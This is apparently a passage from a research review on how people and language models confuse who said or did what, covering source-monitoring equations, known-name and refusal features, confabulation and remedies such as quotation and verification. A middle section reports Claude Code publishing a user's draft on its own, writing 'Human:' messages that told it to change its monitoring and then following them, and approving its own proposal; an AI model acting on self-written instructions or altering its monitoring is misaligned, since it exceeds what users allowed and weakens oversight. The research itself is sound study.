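The source-monitoring framework would predict that a model infers the speaker from qualities of the text, and models do this. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that a text's style can outweigh its label in how a model internally represents who is speaking.

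Models also rely on the quality of the text. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) asked up to 21 models which of two answers to the same question they had written. Models tended to claim the better answer. They were nearly always right when the other answer came from a much weaker model, and worse than chance when it came from a much stronger one. As the framework describes, they were inferring the source from a feature of the text, but quality is a poor guide to who wrote it. Most models still did slightly better than chance after the researchers allowed for the difference in ability, so quality wasn't their only clue.

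When models judge one text at a time, the clues are often too weak to show who wrote it. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most of the ten models tested rarely attributed a text to themselves, and their guesses about which model had written it were close to random.

People also draw on traces of their own thinking. The nearest equivalent in a model is comparing a text with what the model was about to write. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied this in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply for it with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone else had written those words.

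The model usually noticed the interference. The researchers then replaced its stored activations at the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, leaving the reply unchanged. Across five topics, the probability that the model reported interference fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the fifth. In other runs, where the model had chosen the topic itself, a similar replacement made it deny writing text it had written. The model therefore seems to judge authorship partly by whether a text matches its earlier intention. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of check.

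This finding is the strongest parallel with human reality monitoring so far, because the judgment depends on a trace of the model's own processing, and altering that trace produces a false judgment. However, the evidence comes from one older model and a few simple prompts. The trace also only separates the model's text from everyone else's, so it wouldn't help a model identify which of two users made a remark.

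### Assistants that credit users with their own words

Users have reported similar confusions outside the laboratory. In January 2026, Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to find the five worst errors in a draft article. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) reports that the assistant listed five typos, wrote that they were intentional and that it should publish the draft, and then published it. When Dwyer questioned this, it answered, "Ha, no that was your message!"

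In a post on the forum LessWrong, Young describes Claude Code doing something similar while it monitored training runs on its own. It wrote messages that began with "Human:", some of which told it to change its monitoring, and then followed them. Young saw this with two versions of the underlying model, Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Another user on the same page found that Claude had approved its own proposal. When he said he hadn't typed the approval, the model agreed and said it would disregard the approval. The model may have correctly judged the source, or it may simply have accepted what he told it.

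A model may write a message in the user's voice and then treat it as the user's. These are separate events, and the first isn't a memory error. The second has at least two possible explanations. The program around the model may have wrongly marked the message as the user's, in which case the model read a false label correctly. Or the marker may have been right, and the model relied on the wording instead.

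Dwyer first suspected a fault in the program. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), he notes that people have since reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, and that the problems seem to occur when a conversation approaches its maximum length. These reports make it less likely that a fault in one program is the only cause. In any particular case, the exact text that the model received, including its markers, would show whether the program was at fault.

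Confusion about who said what is more likely when several people take part in a conversation. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier studies, describes assistants that attributed information to the wrong participant or merged the beliefs of several participants. In spoken conversations, some mistook a person with a similar voice for the main user. People also confuse similar voices, but an assistant may make this error while listening, before it has to remember who spoke.

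### Do models that confuse speakers also confuse characters?

After a user says that Anna reported Boris, a model can wrongly credit the statement to itself, or reverse the roles and say that Boris reported Anna. There is some reason to expect the same models to make both errors, because both can result from poor retrieval of links between items in the conversation. In the delayed word-pair test, a model had to find a pair in the earlier conversation and retrieve where its second word came from. To answer a question about Boris, it has to find his name and retrieve his role.

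A chat format marks every speaker, but an ordinary story has no such marker for who is the accuser. Li and colleagues changed a model's judgment of who had written a message without affecting its answer about a number in the message. At least some content is therefore independent of the information about the speaker, although they didn't ask the model who had done what to whom.

No published study appears to have measured both errors in the same models, but separate studies have tested Llama 3.3 70B on each. It was by far the best of Ranjan and colleagues' six models at telling sources apart after a delay without feedback, yet Bogdan and Lindsey found that it regularly confused two characters who shared an object in one sentence. This suggests that a model can be good at the first task without being good at the second, but one model isn't enough to show whether the two abilities usually go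 together.

A direct test would be to have the user and the model take turns adding events to a story, then ask the model who added each event and who did what in it. Researchers could check whether the model reverses the characters more often in events whose speaker it gets wrong. This would be more informative than comparing models' average scores, since a generally stronger model might do better on both questions. Researchers could then edit the representation of the speaker, as Li and colleagues did. If this changed the model's answers about the speaker but not about the characters, the two judgments would depend on different information, and a remedy for one error might not reduce the other.

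## How an answer is chosen when the link is weak

People and models often have to say who did what when they haven't retrieved the link between a name and a role. If there are only two people to choose from, a blind guess is right half the time, and a guess based on expectation is right more often when the story is ordinary. So neither a correct answer nor an error proves that the person or model remembered the link, rightly or wrongly.

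### Separating memory from guessing

*Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring* (Batchelder and Riefer, 1990) introduced a family of mathematical models for this problem. A multinomial model uses a tree of hidden steps to predict how often people give each possible answer, such as "Anna said it", "Boris said it" and "nobody said it". Each fork has a probability, which researchers estimate from the answers. Some of these probabilities measure memory and others measure guessing. *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring* (Riefer, Hu and Batchelder, 1994) argued that several guessing biases can combine to distort ordinary source-memory scores, and gave two examples from published research.

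A version that Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder published in 1996 is now widely used. *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring* (Schaper and Bayen, 2025) applied it to memory for which room was named with an object. Students saw the names of 64 household objects, each with the words "in the KITCHEN" or "in the BATHROOM". Half the objects were paired with the expected room and half with the other room, such as shampoo with the kitchen. In the test, the students saw these objects and 32 new ones, and chose a room or "was not presented" for each.

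For an object they had studied, the tree has these steps:

1. With probability *D*, the student recognises the object.
2. A student who recognises it remembers its room with probability *d*.
3. A student who doesn't recognise it guesses that it is old with probability *b*.
4. A student who calls the object old without remembering its room guesses the expected room with probability *g*.

The table gives the answers of one group of 60 students.

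| Where the object had been | "Expected room" | "Unexpected room" | "Not presented" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the expected room | 1,138 | 323 | 459 |
| In the unexpected room | 405 | 987 | 528 |
| Nowhere (new object) | 137 | 70 | 1,713 |

When students correctly called an object old, they chose the right room for 78% of objects from the expected room and 71% of those from the unexpected one. When they wrongly called a new object old, they put it in the expected room 66% of the time (last row). They had never seen these objects, so they must have been guessing. Guessing this way raises the first score and lowers the second, so the difference between them may not mean that students remembered the expected pairs better.

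After allowing for it, the model estimates that students remembered the room for 27% of the recognised objects in expected places and 63% of those in unexpected places. The first estimate is imprecise (its 95% interval runs from 5% to 51%), but a second experiment gave nearly the same estimates. An object in an unexpected place, such as shampoo in a kitchen, is odd enough to remember. Yet while studying the pairs, 55 of the 60 students predicted on average that they would remember the expected ones better.

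### A story with two people

A shorter version of the model is enough for role reversal. Suppose a story says that an auditor accused a mayor, and a reader must later say who made the accusation. The reader knows that both people were in the story, so we can leave out the recognition steps. Most people would expect the auditor to be the accuser. Let *L* be the chance that the reader retrieves the right link between person and role, and *g* the chance that a reader without a link guesses the expected role.

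If the story fits the expectation, the reader is right after retrieving the link or after guessing the expected role:

accuracy (fits) = *L* + (1 − *L*) *g*.

If the mayor accused the auditor, only the unexpected guess is right:

accuracy (contradicts) = *L* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *g*).

With *L* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.8, these are 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92% and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%. The reader's memory is the same for both stories, so the 24-point gap comes entirely from guessing.

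Adding the two equations removes *g*, which leaves

*L* = accuracy (fits) + accuracy (contradicts) − 1.

Here *L* is 0.92 + 0.68 − 1 = 0.60. A test with only ordinary stories could not have found this, because someone who had never read the story but guessed the expected role 92% of the time would also score 92%. That person would score 8% on the reversed story, correctly giving an *L* of 0.92 + 0.08 − 1 = 0.

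The calculation assumes that *L* is the same for both kinds of story, but the experiment with the rooms casts doubt on that. If we apply the calculation to the 78% and 71% above, we get 49% for both kinds of object and miss the difference between them. A story in which the mayor accuses the auditor may likewise be easier to remember because it is surprising.

### When the retrieved link is wrong

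So far, every error has been a bad guess. A reader can also retrieve a link that is false, and sincerely remember the auditor making an accusation that the mayor made. Let *W* be the chance of this. Only the remaining 1 − *L* − *W* of readers guess:

accuracy (fits) = *L* + (1 − *L* − *W*) *g*

accuracy (contradicts) = *L* + (1 − *L* − *W*)(1 − *g*).

The sum minus 1 is now *L* − *W*. The two accuracies can't determine *L* or *W* separately, because a false link cancels a true one. All three readers in this table would get the same scores.

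| Right link (*L*) | Wrong link (*W*) | Expected guess (*g*) | Story fits | Story contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 92% | 68% |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 92% | 68% |
| 0.68 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 92% | 68% |

All the errors in the top row are guesses, while in the bottom row all the errors on stories that fit the expectation are false memories. The uncertainty is even larger when nothing suggests a role, as with two strangers called Anna and Boris. Then *g* is 0.5, and an accuracy of 80% could mean either that readers remembered 60% of the links and guessed the rest, or that they never guessed and a fifth of their memories were false.

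Researchers can't tell guesses from errors caused by a false link just by scoring answers as right or wrong, so they need something more, such as confidence ratings or the option to abstain. A witness who is guessing can say "I don't know" if that option is offered, but one with a false link has no reason to, and may be as sure as a witness who is right, as some people were in the experiments by Kersten and colleagues. If everybody without a link abstained, the remaining errors would measure *W* directly. In practice some people guess anyway, so researchers also have to find out how often they do.

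### What people guess

The stereotype can influence people when they answer, after learning is over. *The Nature of Knowledge Reliance in Source Guessing* (Wulff, 2020) describes experiments in which two people made statements typical of the young ("I rarely get sick") or the old ("I go to church every Sunday"). Each speaker made equal numbers of both. Participants did not yet know the speakers' ages during the study phase, so the stereotype could hardly have shaped how they stored each statement and its speaker. When they could not remember who had made a statement, they still tended to choose the speaker whose age suited it.

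In one of these experiments, Wulff and a colleague tracked the computer mouse as participants moved it towards a speaker's name. People with better source memory took paths that bent less towards the other name (a correlation of −0.36). The path had no reliable relation to the strength of someone's guessing bias, which is how heavily they relied on the stereotype when they didn't remember who had spoken.

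People also guess someone's character from their face. In *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations* (2016), participants had to remember which partners had cooperated and which had cheated. When they had forgotten, they tended to call trustworthy-looking partners cooperators and untrustworthy-looking ones cheaters. This is closer to role reversal than a forgotten room is, because an honest person who looks untrustworthy can be judged a cheater. The effect was statistically clear but small. In a related study, *Trustworthy Tricksters* (2016), violating a negative expectation changed source memory itself when fear of exploitation was high, which is another reason not to assume that *L* is constant.

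People rely on stereotypes mostly when they have no better basis for a guess. According to Wulff, people who can tell during learning how often each source goes with each kind of item tend to guess in line with those frequencies. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* (2023) concludes from earlier research that such frequencies influence guessing and not memory for the source. A regular reader of trial reports has learned that most people named in them are on trial. If that reader half-remembers the name Bernklau, they could guess "defendant" without any prejudice against him, and the same guess would be sensible for nearly any other name in those reports.

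### What models guess

A model can also give the expected answer without having learned the fact. If it says that the author Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, it may have learned that about her, or only that people with names like hers usually come from Sweden. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, separated these cases in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models.

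The researchers used three tests to sort the models' answers into guesswork, rules of thumb and exact recall. An answer counted as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the same question. Otherwise, they classed it as guesswork. To find answers that relied on rules of thumb, they asked about invented people, whom the model could not have learned about, and kept the confident answers that matched a known bias. To find exact recall, they asked about well-known subjects and kept the confident, correct answers that showed no such bias.

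The most important results here are for the invented people, about whom Llama 2 13B gave thousands of confident answers across the different wordings. In the terms of the two-person story, *L* was zero and *g* was high. Asking a model the same question in several ways is a common check for made-up answers, but it can't expose this kind of guess, because a strong expectation also produces consistent answers.

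Saynova and colleagues also found that the models process exact recall and guesswork differently. Exact recall depended on the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the name, as Meng and colleagues had proposed, while guesswork depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt. Blocking the flow of information from the name cut the probability of the answer by about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork. Using such measurements, a small classifier could distinguish four types of output, the fourth being ordinary text that stated no fact, with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

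Researchers can study guessing more directly in models than in people, where psychologists have to infer it from patterns of answers. Guessing also complicates the earlier research on factual recall. Of the 1,209 correct answers that Meng and colleagues analysed, Saynova and colleagues judge that 510 probably relied on rules of thumb and 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. A mixture of all kinds of answer still produced the results usually associated with recall, even though two thirds of the answers in it did not come from recall.

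These facts are about things like birthplaces and citizenship, and none involves two people in one event. The context of such questions also doesn't contain the answer, so the model has none to ignore. It is more worrying when the text states a person's role and the model gives the expected one anyway.

In July 2025 Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, described testing this with a puzzle from the 1970s. A boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The researchers rewrote the puzzle to state that the father was the surgeon, and some commercial models still answered that the surgeon was the mother.

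Gender stereotypes don't explain this error, since they would have favoured the right answer. The models seem to have defaulted to the usual solution to a famous puzzle. A model's *g* may therefore reflect texts that recur in its training data as well as beliefs about the world. A researcher who took "expected" to mean "stereotyped" would have predicted the wrong error. These models are more than a year old, and current ones may not make this mistake. In the 2026 experiment with the bartender and the cocktail, the strongest models rarely gave the plausible answer when the grammar contradicted it.

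### Can an expectation outvote a memory?

The equations above are a threshold model, which treats memory as all or nothing. A reader who retrieves a link uses it, and expectation affects only readers who don't retrieve one. This assumption has been disputed since the 1990s. The psychologist Kinchla criticised it using signal detection theory, in which evidence from memory varies continuously in strength. Batchelder, Riefer and Hu (1994), in *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, replied that the threshold model is a good approximation and that most of the criticism rested on yes-or-no recognition, which is simpler than source judgment. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* later compared a model of each type in five experiments and found the two at least equally valid for measuring bias.

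The continuous version seems more natural for language models, because each layer adds to the residual stream and the final answer depends on the total. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the question of which sport Michael Jordan plays. One pathway led from features for Jordan to "basketball". Another led from the word "sport" to sports in general, which also raised the probability of "basketball". Memory and expectation therefore contributed to the answer at the same time.

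In a simple model of this kind, the link contributes an amount *m* to the log-odds of the right answer, and the expectation adds or subtracts *e*:

log-odds (fits) = *m* + *e*

log-odds (contradicts) = *m* − *e*.

With *m* = 1.60 and *e* = 0.84, the accuracies are again 92% and 68%, so we can't use those two numbers to choose between the accounts either. The accounts predict different accuracies when the expectation is stronger. On the threshold account without false links, accuracy on stories that contradict the expectation can't fall below *L*, which is 60% here, because people who retrieve the link ignore the expectation. On the additive account, raising *e* to 3 lowers accuracy on those stories to about 20%.

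The rewritten puzzle looks more like the second case. Its statement that the father is the surgeon is short and simple, and most models can surely read it, but a very strong expectation seems to have overridden it. Nobody has shown, however, that these models represented the father's role correctly before they gave the wrong answer. Researchers could check this with a probe, and could gradually weaken the expectation by changing the puzzle's familiar wording.

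### Why a model answers at all

Copilot would have done Bernklau little harm if it had answered that it didn't know who he was. Training a model only to continue text doesn't particularly encourage such an answer, and developers train chatbots to give it. A judgment about the name seems to trigger it.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this judgment with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many directions that are often easier to interpret. They asked Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

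They found directions in the middle layers that were active almost only for known names, and others that were active almost only for unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name direction, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name direction. The same directions separated known from unknown names for all four types of name.

The researchers then steered the chat version of the model along these directions. Turning up the "unknown" direction made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing this direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Turning up the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were large, about twice the length of the residual stream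 vector, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The experiments therefore show that these directions can control refusal, but give less evidence of how much they do so in ordinary use.

The "unknown" direction also made later attention heads attend less to the name, including the heads that extract facts about a person. The direction may therefore affect what the model retrieves as well as whether it answers.

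The Anthropic researchers found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for known names and known answers suppress them. The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays. When the researchers turned up the "known" features, it named a sport, seemingly at random.

Their most useful case is an error the model made without any intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off the "I don't know" response, and then given a plausible title. This account of the mechanism is incomplete, however, because turning up the "unknown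 name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

A model can also be wrong when its "known" signal is active. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic, and that steering its known-name features also worked on this wrong belief.

A court reporter may be in the same position as Karpathy. His byline could make his name familiar enough to suppress the answer "I don't know" even if the model never learned what he does. The model would then guess the usual role, defendant. Someone with no published articles, whose name the model doesn't recognize, would be safer. Nobody has tested this with Bernklau's name.

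### Confidence and refusal in small models

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, shows how poorly a model's refusals can match what it knows. Kazei gave 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from 2025. Some were about events after its training data ended, and others about obscure older facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony.

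The model declined 147 questions, all about events after the cutoff. It declined no questions about older facts and got 156 of them wrong. Nearly all the questions about later events mentioned a year, and a recent date seems to have triggered the refusals. A question like "Who is Martin Bernklau?" contains no date, so it lacks that trigger.

The model's confidence in its wording did little to distinguish right answers from others. The tokens in its right answers had an average probability of about 0.90, compared with about 0.86 for its other answers, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Its most confident false answers reached 0.95. Refusals could score just as highly, since a fluent admission of ignorance is also easy to predict.

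A probe on the model's activations before the first word predicted whether it would refuse or give a false answer only about 7 percentage points more accurately than the question's text alone. For predicting whether an answer would be correct, the advantage was 3 points or less. These small gains are a good reason for caution about probes that seem to detect errors. Ferrando and colleagues found an "uncertainty" direction in an older Gemma model that ranked a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one 73% of the time, but part of such a score may come from how hard the question looks.

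In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, the advantage for correctness was 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions. Kazei notes that Llama's developers trained this family of models to decline questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This training may explain the difference, but the comparison can't prove it.

Kazei also steered Qwen towards refusal. Its replies then started like refusals, but only about a third of them went on to decline. Starting the reply with the same words, without steering, worked equally well. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into false answers and left the correct answers intact. So in this model, the steering direction controls whether a reply starts as a refusal, and factual knowledge is stored elsewhere.

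### Is a known name like a familiar face?

These signals resemble human familiarity in that recognising a person takes the place of remembering something about them. In the study by Cash and colleagues, students were readier to accept any place for a face, right or wrong, if the face was famous. A familiar name likewise makes a model readier to answer, but doesn't necessarily supply the fact it needs.

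But familiarity in people also comes from recent exposure. In a 1989 experiment, Larry Jacoby and colleagues had people read a list of names that weren't famous. A day later, people were more likely to mistake those names for famous ones than other non-famous names they hadn't read. They recognised the names but had forgotten the list, so they attributed the familiarity to fame. The studies of known-name signals compared names that models had learned about in training with names they hadn't, so they don't show whether a model would make this mistake.

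To test whether the signal works like human familiarity, one could mention an invented person ten times in a long text that says nothing about his work, then ask the model what he does for a living. If it does work that way, the "known" direction should become more active with each mention, and the model should refuse less often. Repetition should make no difference if the signal reflects only facts in the weights. The test also needs a control, a second invented person whom the text mentions once, because a long text might make the model less likely to refuse questions about anyone.

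People and chatbots also differ in how they come to say "I don't know." Developers train a chatbot to decline, and Qwen learned to do so for recent dates while still answering confidently about old films. A person who can't recall an actor's name usually notices this, whatever the year of the film.

### One experiment for people and models

Researchers could fit the same equations to answers from people and models. Both groups would get short stories in which one of two people with different jobs accuses the other. In one version of each story the expected person makes the accusation, in another the unexpected person does, and in a third the story says only that one of them accused the other. Separate raters would first judge which person they expect to make the accusation. The people and models would then be asked who made it, and could name either person or answer "I don't know".

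The third version serves the same purpose as the new objects in the room experiment. It gives readers no link to retrieve, so it shows how they answer without one. Suppose they abstain half the time, choose the expected person 45% of the time and choose the unexpected person 5% of the time. Then the chance of abstaining without a link is *u* = 0.5, and the chance that a guess names the expected person is *g* = 0.45/0.50 = 0.9.

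Suppose that on stories that contradict the expectation, the same readers are right 66.5% of the time, wrong 18.5% and abstain 15%. Since half of those without a link abstain, 0.15/0.5 = 30% had no link. The other half of that group guessed, which produced 15% × 0.9 = 13.5% wrong answers and 1.5% right ones. Subtracting these guesses leaves

*L* = 0.665 − 0.015 = 0.65

*W* = 0.185 − 0.135 = 0.05.

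About a quarter of the errors were therefore false links, and the rest were guesses. The same steps work separately for stories that fit the expectation, so we don't have to assume that people remember both kinds of story equally well.

The method's weak point is its estimate of *u*. Some readers will remember that a story never said who accused whom, and will abstain more readily than readers who have merely forgotten. That would make the estimate of *u* too high and the estimated share without a link too low. To check, researchers could repeat the test with a penalty for wrong answers, which should raise *u* and leave *L* and *W* unchanged. They should also ask only one question about each story. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), which used a similar model to study whether people remember which ideas they produced with AI, could not fit one tree to two judgments about the same item because the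 answers were too closely related.

People would answer after a delay. Models would do the task twice, once with the stories far back in a long context and once after training on the stories, without them in the context. Given Kazei's results, the models' own confidence would be a poor substitute for abstention, but researchers could record the probability of each name as well as the chosen answer. These probabilities would also help to decide between the threshold and additive accounts.

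Researchers can then test in models whether each parameter measures what it should. Swapping the binding tags in a tenth of the stories, using Feng and Steinhardt's method, should make about a tenth of the correct links wrong without changing *g*. Replacing the jobs with neutral names should bring *g* close to 0.5. Strengthening the known-name direction should lower *u*. If it also changed *L*, the signal would be doing more than human familiarity appears to do. Its effect on attention in Gemma suggests this is possible.

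## Remedies predicted by the source-monitoring account

According to the source-monitoring framework, many memory errors are careless judgments by people who still have the information needed to avoid them. If role reversals arise in this way, three steps should reduce them: asking where the answer comes from, warning of a likely mix-up, and requiring a slower check. These steps add no information about who did what, so if that information is gone, they can only make answers more cautious, which reduces correct answers as well as errors. Confirming the prediction therefore requires a drop in errors without a drop in correct answers.

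### Asking people where a memory came from

Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson published the classic test in 1989. Participants looked at a slide of four people in a cluttered office and then read a description of it. For half of them, the description mentioned objects that weren't in the slide. Some then took a yes/no test on whether each object had been in the slide. Others took a source test, in which they said whether each object came from the slide, the description, both or neither. The misleading description produced extra errors on the yes/no test but not on the source test.

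According to Nuest (1993), in *And That's the Way It Was?*, someone who trusted the description could say that an object was in the picture without claiming to have seen it there. Lindsay and Johnson fixed this problem in a second experiment with a new yes/no test that asked what people remembered seeing, and the results were the same. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports this pattern in 128 older people too.

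In the 1989 experiments, the test came soon after the slide. Nuest showed students the same slide but waited a week before giving them the description and the test. He analysed the answers of 99 students whose mental imagery was clearly more or less vivid than average. The table gives the average number of objects, out of eight, that they said came from the slide. It combines students who read the misleading description with those who read an accurate one.

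| Where the objects really appeared | Yes/no test | Source test |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the picture | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Only in the misleading description | 2.10 | 1.16 |

Nuest's source test seems to have made students more cautious, though he concluded that it prevented the misinformation effect even after a week. Correct answers fell along with false ones. Converting the averages to *d′*, which measures how well people tell two sources apart, gives about 0.47 for both tests. False answers also fell by about half among students who had read the accurate description and so had no misleading suggestion to resist. The misleading description had no statistically reliable overall effect on these errors, so the experiment could hardly show that a source question removed such an effect. The scoring may also have exaggerated the drop, because Nuest counted only the answer "picture" on the source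 test, not "both".

Asking people where a memory came from can also fail because a false memory can seem to come from the original event. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) cites 1994 experiments by Maria Zaragoza and Sean Lane in which people were warned that some items in earlier questions had not been in the slides. On a source test, they still claimed to have seen details that the researchers had only suggested. Answering a question about a scene probably requires picturing it. The suggested detail then has some of the visual quality of a real memory, so a person who checks for that quality will find it.

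### Warning people after the event

Blank and Launay combined results from 25 papers in which people witnessed an event, received false information about it, and got a warning just before the memory test. Because the warning came after people had stored the information, it could only change how they searched their memory or what they reported.

On average, the warnings helped considerably. If people who receive no false information about a detail remember it correctly 80% of the time, Blank and Launay's averages imply that misled people would be right 54% of the time without a warning and 73% with one. The warnings barely reduced accuracy on details that nobody had misrepresented. These results are good evidence that much of the original information survives in memory. Warnings worked best when the researchers also explained why they had planted false information, though only three of the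 papers reported doing this.

However, the results behind these averages vary widely. Higham and colleagues (2017) list six studies in which a warning eliminated the effect and six in which a robust effect remained.

One of those six gives the clearest evidence that some information does become unavailable. In *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994) showed 72 students slides containing objects such as a hammer, then gave them a text that called some of the objects something else, such as a screwdriver. The researchers warned the students about the errors and asked them to write down both versions if they remembered both, so nobody had to choose between them. The students still recalled 36.8% of the details that the text had contradicted, compared with 47.2% of the others.

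Guessing explains part of this gap. The guesses of another 36 students, who never saw the objects, would have been correct for 2.8% of the contradicted details and 7.8% of the others. But a gap of about 12 points remained when the researchers used only objects for which guessing made little difference. So a warning and an invitation to report everything were not enough to help people recall some of the original details.

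*Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026) studies a situation more like reading many similar trial reports. It analyses data from 298 people who watched videos of four surveillance missions and then heard another agent's account of the first one. Some false details in the account were new, and others came from one of the other three missions. Half the participants then read a general warning that such reports can contain mistakes.

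The warning made no reliable difference when people had to produce their own answers. On a multiple-choice test, it reduced the average number of new false details they accepted from 0.49 to 0.31 out of two. For details from another mission, the average fell from 0.34 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. The warning also did not reduce mix-ups between missions that the account had not suggested. Asking "Did I really see this?" gives people little help in rejecting a detail they saw on a different mission.

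This suggests that warnings may not prevent role reversals, which also combine familiar people with familiar actions. None of these experiments tested memory for who did what to whom, but trait transference, the closest human parallel to Bernklau's case, persisted even when a task made listeners question each speaker's honesty. Warnings may still improve people's confidence judgments. Warned participants in Smołka and Rubínová's study were less overconfident, and *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024) found that instructions about misinformation brought witnesses' confidence closer to their accuracy.

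### One prompt, asked in two ways

Asking "Did this come from the picture or the text?" helps when the right and wrong details have different sources, but not when one article names both the accuser and the accused. Checking the source of a role requires asking which words assign it.

Suppose a search tool has put two invented extracts in a model's context:

- By Jonas Roth. A 54-year-old man confessed in court yesterday to abusing a child.
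- Peter Lang was accused by Eva Brandt of paying bribes.

When asked the plain question "Who is Jonas Roth?", a model that relies on which words appear near his name may answer that he is a 54-year-old who confessed to abuse.

The source question is "Copy the words that state Jonas Roth's part in this case, then answer. If there are none, say so." The only words that mention him are "By Jonas Roth", which support the answer that he wrote the article. The model could still copy the sentence about the confession and apply it to him, but a reader or a simple program could then notice that the sentence doesn't contain his name.

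If the question is about Eva Brandt, the model may copy the second extract perfectly but misread it and answer that she was accused of paying bribes. The simple program would accept the quotation because it is genuine and contains both her name and the crime.

If the source question works, that doesn't prove the model's original mistake was a careless judgment. Copying a sentence also repeats the name and role together, just before the answer and away from the other people in the context, which could help a model whose problem was a weak binding.

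### Quotations and citations

Software can almost guarantee that a quotation is genuine. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that restricts a model to text from the retrieved documents once it starts a quotation. Across several models and datasets, 98.1% to 100% of the quotations matched the source exactly. The researchers separately measured whether the answers were correct, and the example of Eva Brandt shows why they should.

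*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a question-answering system for researchers that responds only with passages from the documents. Its instructions forbid paraphrasing and require complete sentences with their context, or an empty result if a document has no relevant information. Such a system can't state a false role in its own words, but it can still select a misleading passage, and readers have to work out for themselves who did what.

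Quotation also depends on keeping the original words. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) compared two ways of storing long conversations to answer questions about them later. On one memory test, a system that kept the conversation verbatim answered 43.9% of the questions correctly, 15.9 percentage points more than a system that kept notes written by a model. However, the verbatim system was worse at declining questions it couldn't answer.

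A citation is a weaker safeguard than a quotation because it only points to a page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether 14 model configurations could tell if a cited page supports a claim. Verma took real citations from American court opinions and lawyers' briefs and altered some of them. The models caught 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught only 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. (Legal analysts agreed with the study's labels 84–88% of the time, so a few of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim after all.)

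When the models accepted a wrong page, it was usually because the page was about the right topic. A checker that works like this would almost never catch the error about Bernklau. An article he wrote about an abuse trial contains both his name and the crime, so it would seem to support the claim that he was convicted.

### Slower checks

Verma also tested GPT-5.4 with and without extended reasoning. The model had the cited page in both cases, so reasoning gave it more computation but no new evidence. The table shows percentages.

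| GPT-5.4 | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Court opinions, no reasoning | 48.5 | 15.6 |
| Court opinions, with reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 |
| Briefs, no reasoning | 64.0 | 14.6 |
| Briefs, with reasoning | 82.0 | 14.4 |

The model caught more errors without rejecting more valid citations, as the careless-judgment explanation predicts. An instruction to verify support on the cited page had a less clear effect. Models caught a larger share of wrong pages, by 10–28 percentage points in court opinions and 7–36 in briefs, but they also rejected more valid citations. At least some of that improvement could come from caution, as in Nuest's experiment.

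Verification questions make the check more specific. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises Chain-of-Verification, a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that test its claims, answers them independently, and revises the draft. If the model wrongly writes that Eva Brandt was accused of bribery, a useful question would be "Who accused whom?" The model should answer it without seeing the draft, so that the error can't influence the answer.

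*Trusting the Tool* also points to evidence that models generally fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and may make it worse. The original text can provide that feedback. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a design in which a model answers each verification question from retrieved documents. If the model's confidence is low, the system fetches more documents, and it flags any claim it still can't verify.

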